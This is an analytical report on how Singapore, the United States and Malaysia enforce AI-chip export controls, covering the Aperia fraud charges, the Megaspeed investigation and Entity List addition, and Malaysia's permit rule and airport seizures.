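| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering | Hearing on 4 January 2027 |
| Superphi | Aperia's customer | 6 of money laundering | Hearing on 4 January 2027 |
| NJ Global Financial | Aperia's customer | 35 of money laundering | Hearing on 4 January 2027 |

The information on pleas comes from *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money* (2026), a news report of 1 July. On 6 July, Wei and the three Aperia companies said through their lawyers that they would fight the charges.

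### What prosecutors must prove

The main charge is under section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud in connection with contracts for goods and services. The offence took effect on 28 July 2023 (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2023), a few months before the alleged lies began in November 2023. A related provision, in force since 2020, covers only fraud that is not directly connected with such contracts (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2023).

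Under section 424B, prosecutors must show that the defendant made a false representation and acted fraudulently or dishonestly. They do not have to prove that the victim was induced to do something, as they would for the older offence of cheating, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act*. The false statement also does not have to be "material", under the text reproduced in LawPlayer's *§ 424B — Fraud by false representation, non-disclosure or abuse of position*. Shanmugam told reporters that fraud meant inducing someone to act as they otherwise would not have done. That is a fair description of cheating, but section 424B requires less.

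The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* explains this feature using the Libor scandal, in which bankers manipulated a benchmark interest rate and it was hard to prove that any particular victim had relied on their false figures. The feature also suits server cases. In a cheating trial, a defence lawyer could argue that a supplier eager for a large order might have sold the servers anyway. Under section 424B, Dell does not have to convince a court that it would have refused.

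Prosecutors still need the emails and order forms in which the buyer described itself. Suppliers hold many of these, and police complain that Supermicro gave them only limited cooperation in the related inquiry into the company Megaspeed.

Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both. A convicted company can only be fined.

#### What the buyers allegedly told the suppliers

Police say that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end-user of the servers. Li allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

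These charges differ from the case Shanmugam first described. In March 2025 he said that customs documents might have misstated the servers' final destination, in which case Singapore's own agencies "would have been defrauded". The charges that followed instead allege that the suppliers were deceived about who would use or hold the servers. Prosecutors have not accused the suppliers or Nvidia of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

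The change probably makes the case easier to prove. To show that a company lied about a destination, police need foreign records of where the servers went after Malaysia, but they may be able to show that Aperia was not the end-user just by proving that it sold the servers to somebody else. The 917 servers that Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly acquired would be evidence of such a sale, wherever the servers are now. Police can check Li's statement that he was an employee against records in Singapore. It also helps that the company named in the first conspiracy charges is Dell's Singapore branch, so at least one alleged victim was in the country.

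Dishonesty may be harder to establish. Wei's lawyers say that the deals involved US and other suppliers and customers and had to comply with several countries' rules, and they want the court to consider the "regulatory flux" of the period (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). US rules did change repeatedly in those years, but that would be a better defence to a charge of breaking US export law than to a charge of lying, since a rule change would not make a false statement about the end-user true. It might still help a defendant who argues that he honestly misunderstood what the supplier was asking, because the meaning of "end-user" is unclear when a company buys servers to rent them out.

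#### Money laundering and the later buyers

The charges against Shi and his companies rest on another law, which punishes people for handling the benefits of crime. Prosecutors say that the two companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud, and that Shi consented to the purchases. They do not say that he lied to Dell or anyone else. Under this theory, a server obtained by lying to the supplier is like a stolen car, and a later buyer can commit a crime by acquiring it.

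If the courts accept the theory, it will extend Singapore's reach considerably, because the person who lies to the supplier is often a front for the real buyer. Shi could receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each charge. The companies face fines of up to S$1 million a charge or twice the value of the criminal benefits, whichever is greater. Prosecutors will still have to prove that Aperia committed fraud, so an acquittal in the first case would badly weaken the second.

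### Why the final destination still matters

Police did not allege in their April or July 2026 announcements that any server had reached China. The end-user charges do not strictly require that one did, but the destination matters because it would explain the motive for lying.

Evidence that the servers went to China would help to prove dishonesty, because it would point to a motive for lying. Dell and Supermicro could not lawfully supply a customer in China without a US licence, which they would be unlikely to get, so a company buying for such a customer has a strong reason to hide it, while a company buying servers to resell in Malaysia has little reason to hide that. The offence would be the same if the lie concealed a buyer in some other country.

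In the case Shanmugam first described, the company had declared a final destination to Singapore customs. Making such a declaration falsely can be a crime in itself. He warned at the time that the final charges would depend on what the United States and Malaysia could provide.

### Advisories to exporters

Singapore has no separate permit requirement for AI chips. When a reporter asked in March 2025 about new laws, Shanmugam replied that "the issue is not with the law", though he did not rule out changing it later. The government has mostly used advisories instead.

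The April 2025 advisory "encouraged" companies to know their customers, screen end-users, look for warning signs such as odd shipping routes and take legal advice, none of which is compulsory. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* mentions another advisory, which the authorities issued in June 2025, on accurate declarations in export permits.

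Singapore Customs' *Advisory* (2025), issued on 14 October, was more specific. Customs now expects traders applying for permits to give a clear description of the goods, the brand, the model, the supplier or manufacturer and the ultimate use. A trader should no longer describe a rack of Nvidia servers with a generic customs phrase. The advisory created no new ban, but the added details should help officers notice chips passing through, and prosecutors can later check whether those details were true. Customs explicitly said it would act against misdeclaration used to evade export controls.

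Singapore could go further under its existing law. According to *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls*, a presentation for Singapore Customs (Feroz, 2025), exporters need a permit for any goods that they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect are for weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia had invoked its own such provision for AI chips, but Singapore did not do so in its April or October advisory. Even listing the chips as strategic goods would not cover all cargo in transit. Unless the goods are also on a separate transit or transhipment list, they need a permit only if they stay in a free-trade zone for more than 21 days after arriving by air, or 45 days after arriving by sea.

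### What fraud law does not reach

Suppose a Singapore company buys 100 servers, truthfully tells Dell that it will run them in its own data centre in Malaysia, and does so for a year. It then accepts an offer from a buyer in Shenzhen and ships them there. Under US law this is a re-export that needs a licence. Under section 424B there may be no offence, because the company's statement was true when it made it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had planned the resale from the start. They could not rely on the money-laundering theory either, since the servers would not be the proceeds of an earlier fraud. If the sale to Shenzhen were handled entirely from Malaysia, Singapore customs would not receive a declaration to check.

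A buyer can also avoid a fraud charge by saying nothing about who will use the chips. Section 424B covers a dishonest failure to disclose information only where the person has a legal duty to disclose it, and an advisory that encourages good practice is unlikely to create that duty. A supplier that doesn't ask about the end-user therefore makes it harder for Singapore's police to build a case against a dishonest buyer. The November 2026 rule may reduce this problem by forcing more buyers to state who will use the chips. But some of those statements will go directly to officials in Washington, and it may be difficult to treat false ones as crimes committed in Singapore.

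The approach is also slow. Prosecutors charged the first three men in February 2025, and their cases were still unresolved 21 months later. Under fraud law, courts can punish the people who moved the servers and take away their profits, which may deter others, but this does little to bring back the servers. In July 2026 police listed a bungalow and some bank balances among the assets they had secured, but no servers.

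## Megaspeed: a case that Singapore and the United States both investigated

The Singapore investigation that began in February 2025 also covered Megaspeed International, a far larger buyer of Nvidia hardware than any company that prosecutors there have charged. US officials were already investigating Megaspeed at the time, but Singapore's police did not know. In early December 2026 both inquiries were still open, and neither government had announced charges against the company.

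### What Megaspeed is and what it bought

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company that began in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games company. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, took over ownership that November. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was a director of Megaspeed between the two changes of ownership. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is now the only registered director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

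Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Liang cites. That made Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) summarised a *New York Times* investigation of the company in a letter to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The investigation described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and executives based mostly in China, and reported that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The boxed chips are ambiguous evidence of diversion because they were still in Malaysia, and a company might leave chips packed either because it planned to ship them to China or because it had bought them faster than it could install them.

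Before the November 2026 rule, a company with no Chinese parent could in practice buy chips for a Malaysian data centre without a US licence. Megaspeed could still have broken US law by sending servers on to China. And if prosecutors could show that Megaspeed was really run from China, the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese firms abroad would have applied even if every server stayed in Malaysia.

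US officials have spoken only of "potential export control violations" and possible diversion, so it is unclear how much weight they give to the second possibility. Singapore's police are instead investigating whether anyone made false declarations there.

### Two inquiries and one visit

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. The date comes from a joint statement by Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026), released on 16 November 2026. Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of the US interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025.

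For about four months, two friendly governments were investigating the same company, and at least one of them did not know about the other's investigation. US officials may have had a good reason to keep quiet, since news of an inquiry can leak to its target. But by March 2025, when Singapore publicly asked the United States for information about servers, US investigators had been looking at one of the region's biggest buyers for months.

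In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. According to Cotton's letter, the trade ended because Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling that summer. Both explanations may be true, but Megaspeed had little choice after Nvidia cut it off.

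On 24 June, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in Singapore, with Alice Huang, then its chief executive, present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport because she was a Hong Kong resident and might leave. The US statement calls the visit an "enforcement action" that BIS agents carried out together with Singaporean law enforcement, whereas the Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a voluntary check by BIS and presents the police interview as part of Singapore's separate investigation. The Singaporean description fits the law better, as BIS has no power to compel anyone in Singapore.

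The check could not have settled where the servers were, because according to the ministry they had gone on to Malaysia. BIS agents at Megaspeed's premises could only ask about them and look at documents. After the visit, the Justice Department took the lead in what was now a criminal investigation.

### The dispute over evidence from Supermicro

Singapore's police needed foreign records to find out whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia, contrary to what the buyers had declared. They particularly wanted information relating to Supermicro, the US server maker that also features in the separate fraud charges over servers sent to Malaysia.

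Supermicro "provided limited cooperation", according to the ministry. On 7 July 2025, police and state prosecutors asked US authorities for help in securing the company's cooperation. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. On 12 November 2026, the ministry said that Singapore had still received only limited information or assistance about Supermicro.

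Prime Minister Lawrence Wong put it more gently when he spoke to reporters in Canberra on 24 November. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* quotes him as saying, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong, 2026). So Singapore's complaint is that the US gave some help, but slowly and incompletely.

The US joint statement came four days after the complaint and did not mention Singapore's requests. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that, when asked about the requests, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply. The Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement that it had arrested Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others. Prosecutors accuse them of sending about US$2.5 billion of servers to China through a front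 company in South-East Asia. They have not charged Supermicro itself.

That reply does not answer the complaint, but it suggests a possible reason for the delay. US prosecutors were preparing a case about the same supplier, and they may not have wanted to share evidence with a foreign police force before using it themselves. The transfer of the Megaspeed case from Commerce to Justice may also have added to the delay.

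No US agency has contradicted Singapore's account, but it comes from only one side. The ministry has not said which records the police wanted, or whether they made a formal request for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one country gathers evidence for another's courts. Supermicro has an office in Singapore, where the police have powers, and the ministry has not explained why those powers were not enough. The most likely explanation is that the important sales records were in the United States. If so, Singapore's police could not compel their release and needed the US government's help, just as US agents need the Singapore government's help to obtain records there.

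### The release of Alice Huang

In February 2026 Singapore's police, after consulting state prosecutors, concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the possibly inaccurate declarations. The finding concerned only Huang and did not clear Megaspeed or establish that the servers had stayed in Malaysia. The police reached it without all the information they had been requesting since July 2025.

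They did conclude that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. She was not registered as a director, although the ministry describes her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers at the time. The police gave her a stern warning instead of seeking prosecution, and the authorities barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February 2026 and left the same day. The ministry says it has handled other cases similarly.

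The police had held her passport for eight months. For at least part of that time, the US Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into her company. Singapore has an extradition treaty with the United States, but neither government has reported a US charge against her or a request to extradite her. Perhaps US prosecutors also lacked enough evidence.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, so after Alice Huang left, the police could no longer question any of the individuals in person unless one chose to come.

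### Why both governments went public

Megaspeed had been in the news since October 2025, but the case became a political crisis only in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the intelligence allegation, and Singapore says it never investigated her for espionage.

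American critics mostly blamed the Commerce Department, not Singapore. *The New York Times* reported on 9 November that Commerce had halted its investigation in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators, citing the approval of senior Commerce officials. Commerce denied that those officials had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*).

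In their joint statement, the US Commerce and Justice departments promised to correct "inaccurate information" in public reporting, but did not name the reports. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, reads the statement as a denial that the investigation had stalled. But the last date in the departments' account of the case is June 2025. They present the handover to Justice as the next step after the check at Megaspeed and do not say what investigators did over the following 17 months, so the statement does not establish whether the inquiry slowed down.

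Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all supported restrictions on Megaspeed, but that only Commerce could impose them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). "Commerce has the pen," he said (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on additions to the Entity List by majority vote (Federal Register, 2024). If the Treasury took part, the three departments Bessent named could have outvoted the other two. But Commerce chairs the committee and, through BIS, maintains the list, so it may have been able to delay a decision even without the votes to block it.

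*Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), from the Senate Commerce Committee, describes a letter in which Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of failing to enforce its own controls. In early December she asked for a public hearing with Lutnick on 17 December. Cotton, a Republican, had asked Commerce in October 2025 to investigate Megaspeed. Commerce had opened an investigation the year before, and the check in Singapore came almost four months before Cotton's request.

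Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 15 November 2026 it said that it conducted a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export controls. A full count, with serial numbers and locations, could strongly support or undermine its denial, but only if investigators can verify the count. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that Megaspeed had not diverted Nvidia chips to China, though he admitted to "leakages" of chips to the country, according to Toh's *Singapore Highlighted in US Senate Grilling of Jensen Huang* (2026). He is not a neutral witness, because Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's major customers.

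Singapore and the United States both say that BIS checked Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, that Alice Huang was then its chief executive, that officials interviewed her, and that investigations continue. Neither government has publicly said that a particular Megaspeed server reached China. The main open dispute is over how much the United States helped Singapore afterwards, and only Singapore has given an account of that.

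### The Entity List addition of 23 November 2026

On 23 November, ten days after Bessent's remarks, BIS filed a rule to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The rule was scheduled for publication on 25 November.

| Company | Listed under | Connection to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The company itself |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Parent company |
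| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Subsidiary |

Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies any item subject to US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers much more than AI chips. Liang notes that listed companies may struggle to get spare parts, which data centres need regularly. BIS also says that any transaction with a listed company is a "red flag", which may deter suppliers even where no licence is needed.

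The listing's practical effect is probably on Megaspeed's repairs, upgrades and purchases from other suppliers. It does not require the company to hand over or switch off servers it already has, and it does not cut off new chips from Nvidia, which had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. Megaspeed will find it difficult to get off the list because the committee can remove a company only by unanimous vote.

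BIS based the listing on "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to the rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). This is a judgement about what the companies might be doing or might do later, and a company could pose such a risk because of its ownership, customers or poor records without ever having diverted a chip. The committee can also act without giving the companies notice or a chance to comment, whereas a criminal court would require proof of a specific offence.

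BIS has made stronger allegations against other companies than it made against Megaspeed. In an earlier Federal Register rule, it listed companies in Turkey because they "have diverted or attempted to divert" controlled US goods to Russia. BIS may have lacked the evidence to say the same of Megaspeed, or it may have wanted to avoid disclosing evidence that prosecutors could use later. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

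The United States could penalise Megaspeed while Singapore could not yet charge it because the US standard was lower. BIS needed only to judge that the companies were a risk, but Singapore's prosecutors would have to prove that a particular declaration was false and that the person who made it was dishonest.

### The information-sharing mechanism under discussion

The two governments have started to discuss a more regular arrangement. Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the case with US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau during her visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November, and both sides agreed to keep communicating about it. On 24 November, Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was working with Washington to share information and create "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement".

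This would fit Singapore's policy of not enforcing other countries' unilateral controls. Singapore would supply information, and the United States would decide whether to refuse a licence, list a company or bring charges. In the Megaspeed case, both countries are trying to establish who used the chips and to verify the documents used in the purchases. Singapore's customs authority could have useful records because it has asked for more detailed permit applications since October 2025.

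Lawrence Wong conceded that the task was complex because Singapore does not have full information about where the chips ended up. Customs records are little help once a server has left Malaysia, or if it never passed through Singapore. The governments have not announced a timetable, a legal basis, the kinds of data they would exchange, or whether Washington would have to answer Singapore's requests. An arrangement that only sent information to Washington would help BIS with its listings, but it would not have given Singapore's police the Supermicro records.

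## Malaysia: export permits and airport seizures

The servers in both of Singapore's investigations went on to Malaysia, so Malaysian officers had the best chance of noticing if anyone later shipped them to China. But Malaysia had no export control aimed at AI chips until July 2025. It now requires a permit to take them out of the country, and in 2026 its customs officers seized two shipments of servers that lacked one. Malaysia still doesn't require a permit to bring chips in, and in December 2026 the trade minister told parliament that the government did not know who was importing them.

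### The July 2025 permit rule

On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips "of US origin" now needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. Transit means bringing goods into the country to take them out again, and transshipment roughly means moving them from one ship or aircraft to another on the way. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) presents the rule as a way to "close regulatory gaps" while the ministry considers adding the chips to the Act's list of strategic items.

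The ministry could act without changing that list because section 12 of the Act is a catch-all that covers unlisted goods that may serve a "restricted activity". That term means work that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in such work.

MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) sets the technical limits. It covers chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's H200 scores more than three times that. The directive also covers some less powerful chips that have high performance for their silicon area, and any server that contains a covered chip. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. These thresholds match the US ones, and the Malaysian code for the chips,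 3U090, resembles the US code, 3A090.

Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, an exporter emails a form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before a shipment. The form identifies the chip, the end-user, the intended use, the carrier and the final destination. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. The rule also applies in free-trade zones, where much of Malaysia's transit cargo changes planes or ships.

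An exporter who needs a permit must submit the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin with the application. On its form, MITI asks for the US licence "if applicable". In practice, Malaysia has made a US licence part of its own export procedure, which Singapore has not done. MITI still decides each permit itself, and Malaysia says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. But because BIS presumes denial for re-exports of these chips to China, an honest exporter in Malaysia will rarely have the documents needed to apply to ship them there.

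MITI announced a permit requirement for all exports of US-origin chips, but the directive requires exporters to give notice only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a restricted activity. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded in August 2025 that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction need not notify anyone. It also noted that the directive applies regardless of where a chip comes from, so a sufficiently powerful Chinese chip would be covered. In its guide, MITI interprets the notice requirement more broadly, telling exporters to submit the form whenever a chip meets the technical limits or they cannot tell whether it does.

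Knowingly breaking the notice rule carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about US$2.4 million), or both. A company can be fined up to 20 million ringgit. Unintentional violations carry half these maximum penalties.

### Why imports need no permit

The rule covers only goods leaving Malaysia because the Act has the same limit. The Act's long title, as it appeared in the bill, refers to the "export, transhipment, transit and brokering" of strategic items. Section 12 deals with export, transshipment and transit, so MITI probably could not have used it to license imports.

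That made sense for a law meant to stop goods such as centrifuge parts from leaving Malaysia. But AI servers may spend months in a Malaysian data centre before anyone ships them out, or stay there while a Chinese company rents them. Licensing imports would also slow an industry that accounted for 43.9 percent of Malaysia's approved investment in the first half of 2026.

That figure comes from *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), which also reports that Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end-users. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. Nvidia may therefore know more about who uses its chips in a Malaysian data centre than the Malaysian government does.

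Suppose a company renting space in a data centre imports 100 servers and later sends 60 of them through the airport labelled as computer parts. It has not applied for an export permit, and the ministry has no import permit showing that the servers arrived. Customs will catch the shipment only if someone opens the boxes or reports the shipment. If the ministry knew about the original 100 servers, an inspector could count them at the data centre.

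### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Customs officers twice found servers containing advanced AI chips in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026. They found 72 servers when they inspected cargo on 5 June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), a Reuters report. They found another 30 on 15 October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report. The table's value for the October shipment is the more exact figure from AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026).

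| | June seizure | October seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Date found | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Total value | 52.9 million ringgit | 49.5 million ringgit |
| Average value per server | 0.73 million ringgit | 1.65 million ringgit |
| False description | "Computer components" | Electric components |
| Intended destination | Another Asian country | Another Asian country |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each. They may have held newer chips or more of them, or customs may have valued them differently.

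In both cases, the shippers had flown the servers in and planned to send them on without a Malaysian permit. Customs said listing Malaysia as a transit stop was meant to avoid restrictions on the way to the final destination. An exporter could then describe the cargo as bound for Malaysia, which would attract less suspicion than a shipment to China. Customs has not publicly named the final destination in either case. China is the obvious candidate, since it is the main Asian market that cannot freely buy such chips, but the seizures do not prove the servers were going there.

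The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. It is unclear whether the October shipment is one of the five, or whether the others also involved AI servers. If she is right, the syndicate lost 72 servers in June and was using the same airport zone and much the same false description four months later. It must have thought the profits were worth the risk, or that officers would miss most of its shipments.

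The seized servers were passing through Malaysia, and customs has not reported that any came from a Malaysian data centre. The seizures are therefore evidence about Malaysia as a stopover for cargo from elsewhere in Asia, but they provide little evidence about whether companies are selling off servers already installed in the country, which was the main question about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

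### Changing statements about Speedmatrix

That subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space in Malaysian data centres and brought in its own servers. When Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026, Malaysian ministers gave several accounts of what they were doing about it.

On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", according to Teoh. Two days later he told reporters that Malaysia would cooperate if it received a formal request, according to Awani's *Malaysia sedia bekerjasama dalam siasatan Speedmatrix jika terima permohonan rasmi* (2026). He added that he did not see which law to apply if Speedmatrix had bought chips for its own use in a data centre it rented, though any restriction on re-exporting them would need a closer look. Johari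 had a point, because Malaysian law did not require Speedmatrix to have a permit to import the chips or the data centre to disclose who used them.

The ministry sounded more concerned on 13 November. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that MITI was now working with customs to find out whether the companies had re-exported any of the chips they imported. The ministry said that officials' visits to the data centres were routine monitoring of the sector and did not amount to clearance. The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that chips linked to Megaspeed had left Malaysia, according to The Star's *No sign AI chips taken out* (2026). His statement is weak evidence that they stayed, because Malaysia had no complete record of what had arrived and was still checking for re-exports.

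On 14 November the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, revealed that police had been investigating alleged diversion of AI chips through Malaysia since April 2025. The investigation, under the Strategic Trade Act, also involved the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Saifuddin said MITI was the lead agency and police updated it regularly. He declined to say whether investigators had found evidence of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

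Johari, the MITI minister, had thus said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation while his ministry was leading an inquiry into the wider problem. Both can be true if the police were looking at diversion in general and had not singled out Speedmatrix. But Megaspeed's affiliates were by far the best-known buyers in the region, and it would be odd for a 19-month inquiry into Nvidia chips in Malaysia to overlook the Malaysian affiliate. Johari may have meant only that there was no separate case against the company, or he may not have been well briefed.

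The April 2025 start date raises another difficulty because Malaysia only introduced its permit for AI chips on 14 July 2025. If servers left the country before then, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone broke the Strategic Trade Act, unless they can link the shipment to weapons of mass destruction. Shippers who lied to customs could still face charges under customs law. On 19 November, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been re-exported in line with domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). That law may have required very little of shipments made before the permit was introduced.

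The government became firmer after BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on the Entity List. On 18 November, before the listing, Johari had said he would inform Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects of the new US licensing rules once Washington officially explained them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). By 1 December, Malaysia had told operators at these projects not to host the seven listed companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The article calls this both a request and an order, so it is unclear whether an operator that ignored it would break Malaysian law.

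If operators follow the instruction, Malaysia will have gone further than the US, whose Entity List does not in itself require a landlord to evict the companies. The instruction is hard to reconcile with the ministry's 13 November statement that Malaysia does not enforce unilateral foreign controls, although the same statement said that companies in Malaysia should take such controls into account.

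The instruction could also make Speedmatrix's servers harder to track. While they are running in a known data centre, an official can count them. If the operator ends the lease, Speedmatrix has to move, sell or store them, and each step gives someone an opportunity to send them abroad. An inventory before any eviction would reduce that risk.

### The request for a list of importers

On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of the companies and data centre operators that import Nvidia chips into Malaysia, according to The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026). In a remark to parliament quoted by The News International, he asked how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

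Malaysia approved the 117 data centre projects and can find out who runs them, but it lacks a reliable record of their tenants and of the people who bring in the hardware. Speedmatrix was a tenant with its own servers, so it would not have appeared on a list of data centre operators.

Washington could provide part of what Johari wants, because BIS should learn the names of many new buyers from the licence applications that the November 2026 rule requires. Nvidia and the companies that build and sell the servers probably have the best records for chips that needed no licence. But those records may name only the first buyer, and a server can be sold several times before it reaches a data centre.

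BIS may also be reluctant to share the names because licence applications contain commercial secrets, and a list circulating among several Malaysian agencies could warn a company under investigation. Malaysia now complains, much as Singapore's police do, that Washington is holding information local officials need.

One reply to Johari is that Malaysia could collect the information itself, by requiring importers to register high-performance chips or data centres to report who owns and uses the servers in their buildings. Neither step would require banning Chinese customers. Malaysia would probably need new legislation, and operators would dislike the paperwork, but the government would not have to wait for Washington.

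The United States does not appear to have answered the request publicly by 6 December. That day, CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Anwar had told Johari and the second finance minister to find out how the US restrictions were affecting Malaysia's semiconductor industry. Anwar had already told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce its export laws but would not accept conditions barring Chinese companies from investing in the country.

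### What the permit has changed

The rule gives smugglers a reason to lie about what they are shipping. In early 2025, a trader who openly declared a crate of Nvidia servers in transit through Kuala Lumpur would normally have needed no Malaysian permit, whatever US law required. The same declaration today should prompt an officer to ask for one. A false declaration can be a separate offence under the Customs Act 1967, and MITI warned in November 2026 that giving customs false information about such chips was a serious offence.

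Adding the chips to the strategic items list would strengthen the rule, because exporters of listed goods need a permit whether or not they suspect a link to weapons. MITI was considering this in July 2025, and the law firm DNH's *MITI directive on export transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips* mentions amendments to the Act proposed for 2026.

The two seizures total 102 servers worth about 102 million ringgit (US$25 million), roughly 1 percent of the value of the servers in the US case against Supermicro's co-founder. In August 2025, a month after the permit took effect, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over shipments worth tens of millions of dollars that allegedly went through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. The seizures show that customs is willing to hold expensive cargo without publicly demonstrating that it was meant for a weapon.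 Foreign diplomats had doubted this when Malaysia passed the Act. The seizures cannot show whether smuggling has fallen, because nobody knows how many servers still pass through Malaysia undetected.

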